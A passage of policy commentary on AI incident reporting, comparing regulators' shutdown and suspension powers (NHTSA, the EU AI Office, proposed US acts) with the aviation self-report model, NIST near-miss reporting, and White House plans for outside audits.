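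NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles could act on what they learned because NHTSA can order recalls and the DMV can suspend permits. The EU's AI Office has comparable power over general-purpose models on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security some power of this kind, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. But companies have a stronger reason to hide near misses from an agency that can shut down their systems. Aviation addresses this by having NASA collect self-reports and leaving enforcement to the FAA. The October guidance is partly similar, since companies can report near misses to NIST, which sets standards and doesn't punish anyone.

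Companies also choose what to put in a report. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, wants outside auditors to check companies' safety claims and says officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He plans to work with the Justice Department and other agencies on enforcement under existing law. Legal experts doubt that those laws fit AI models well, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.
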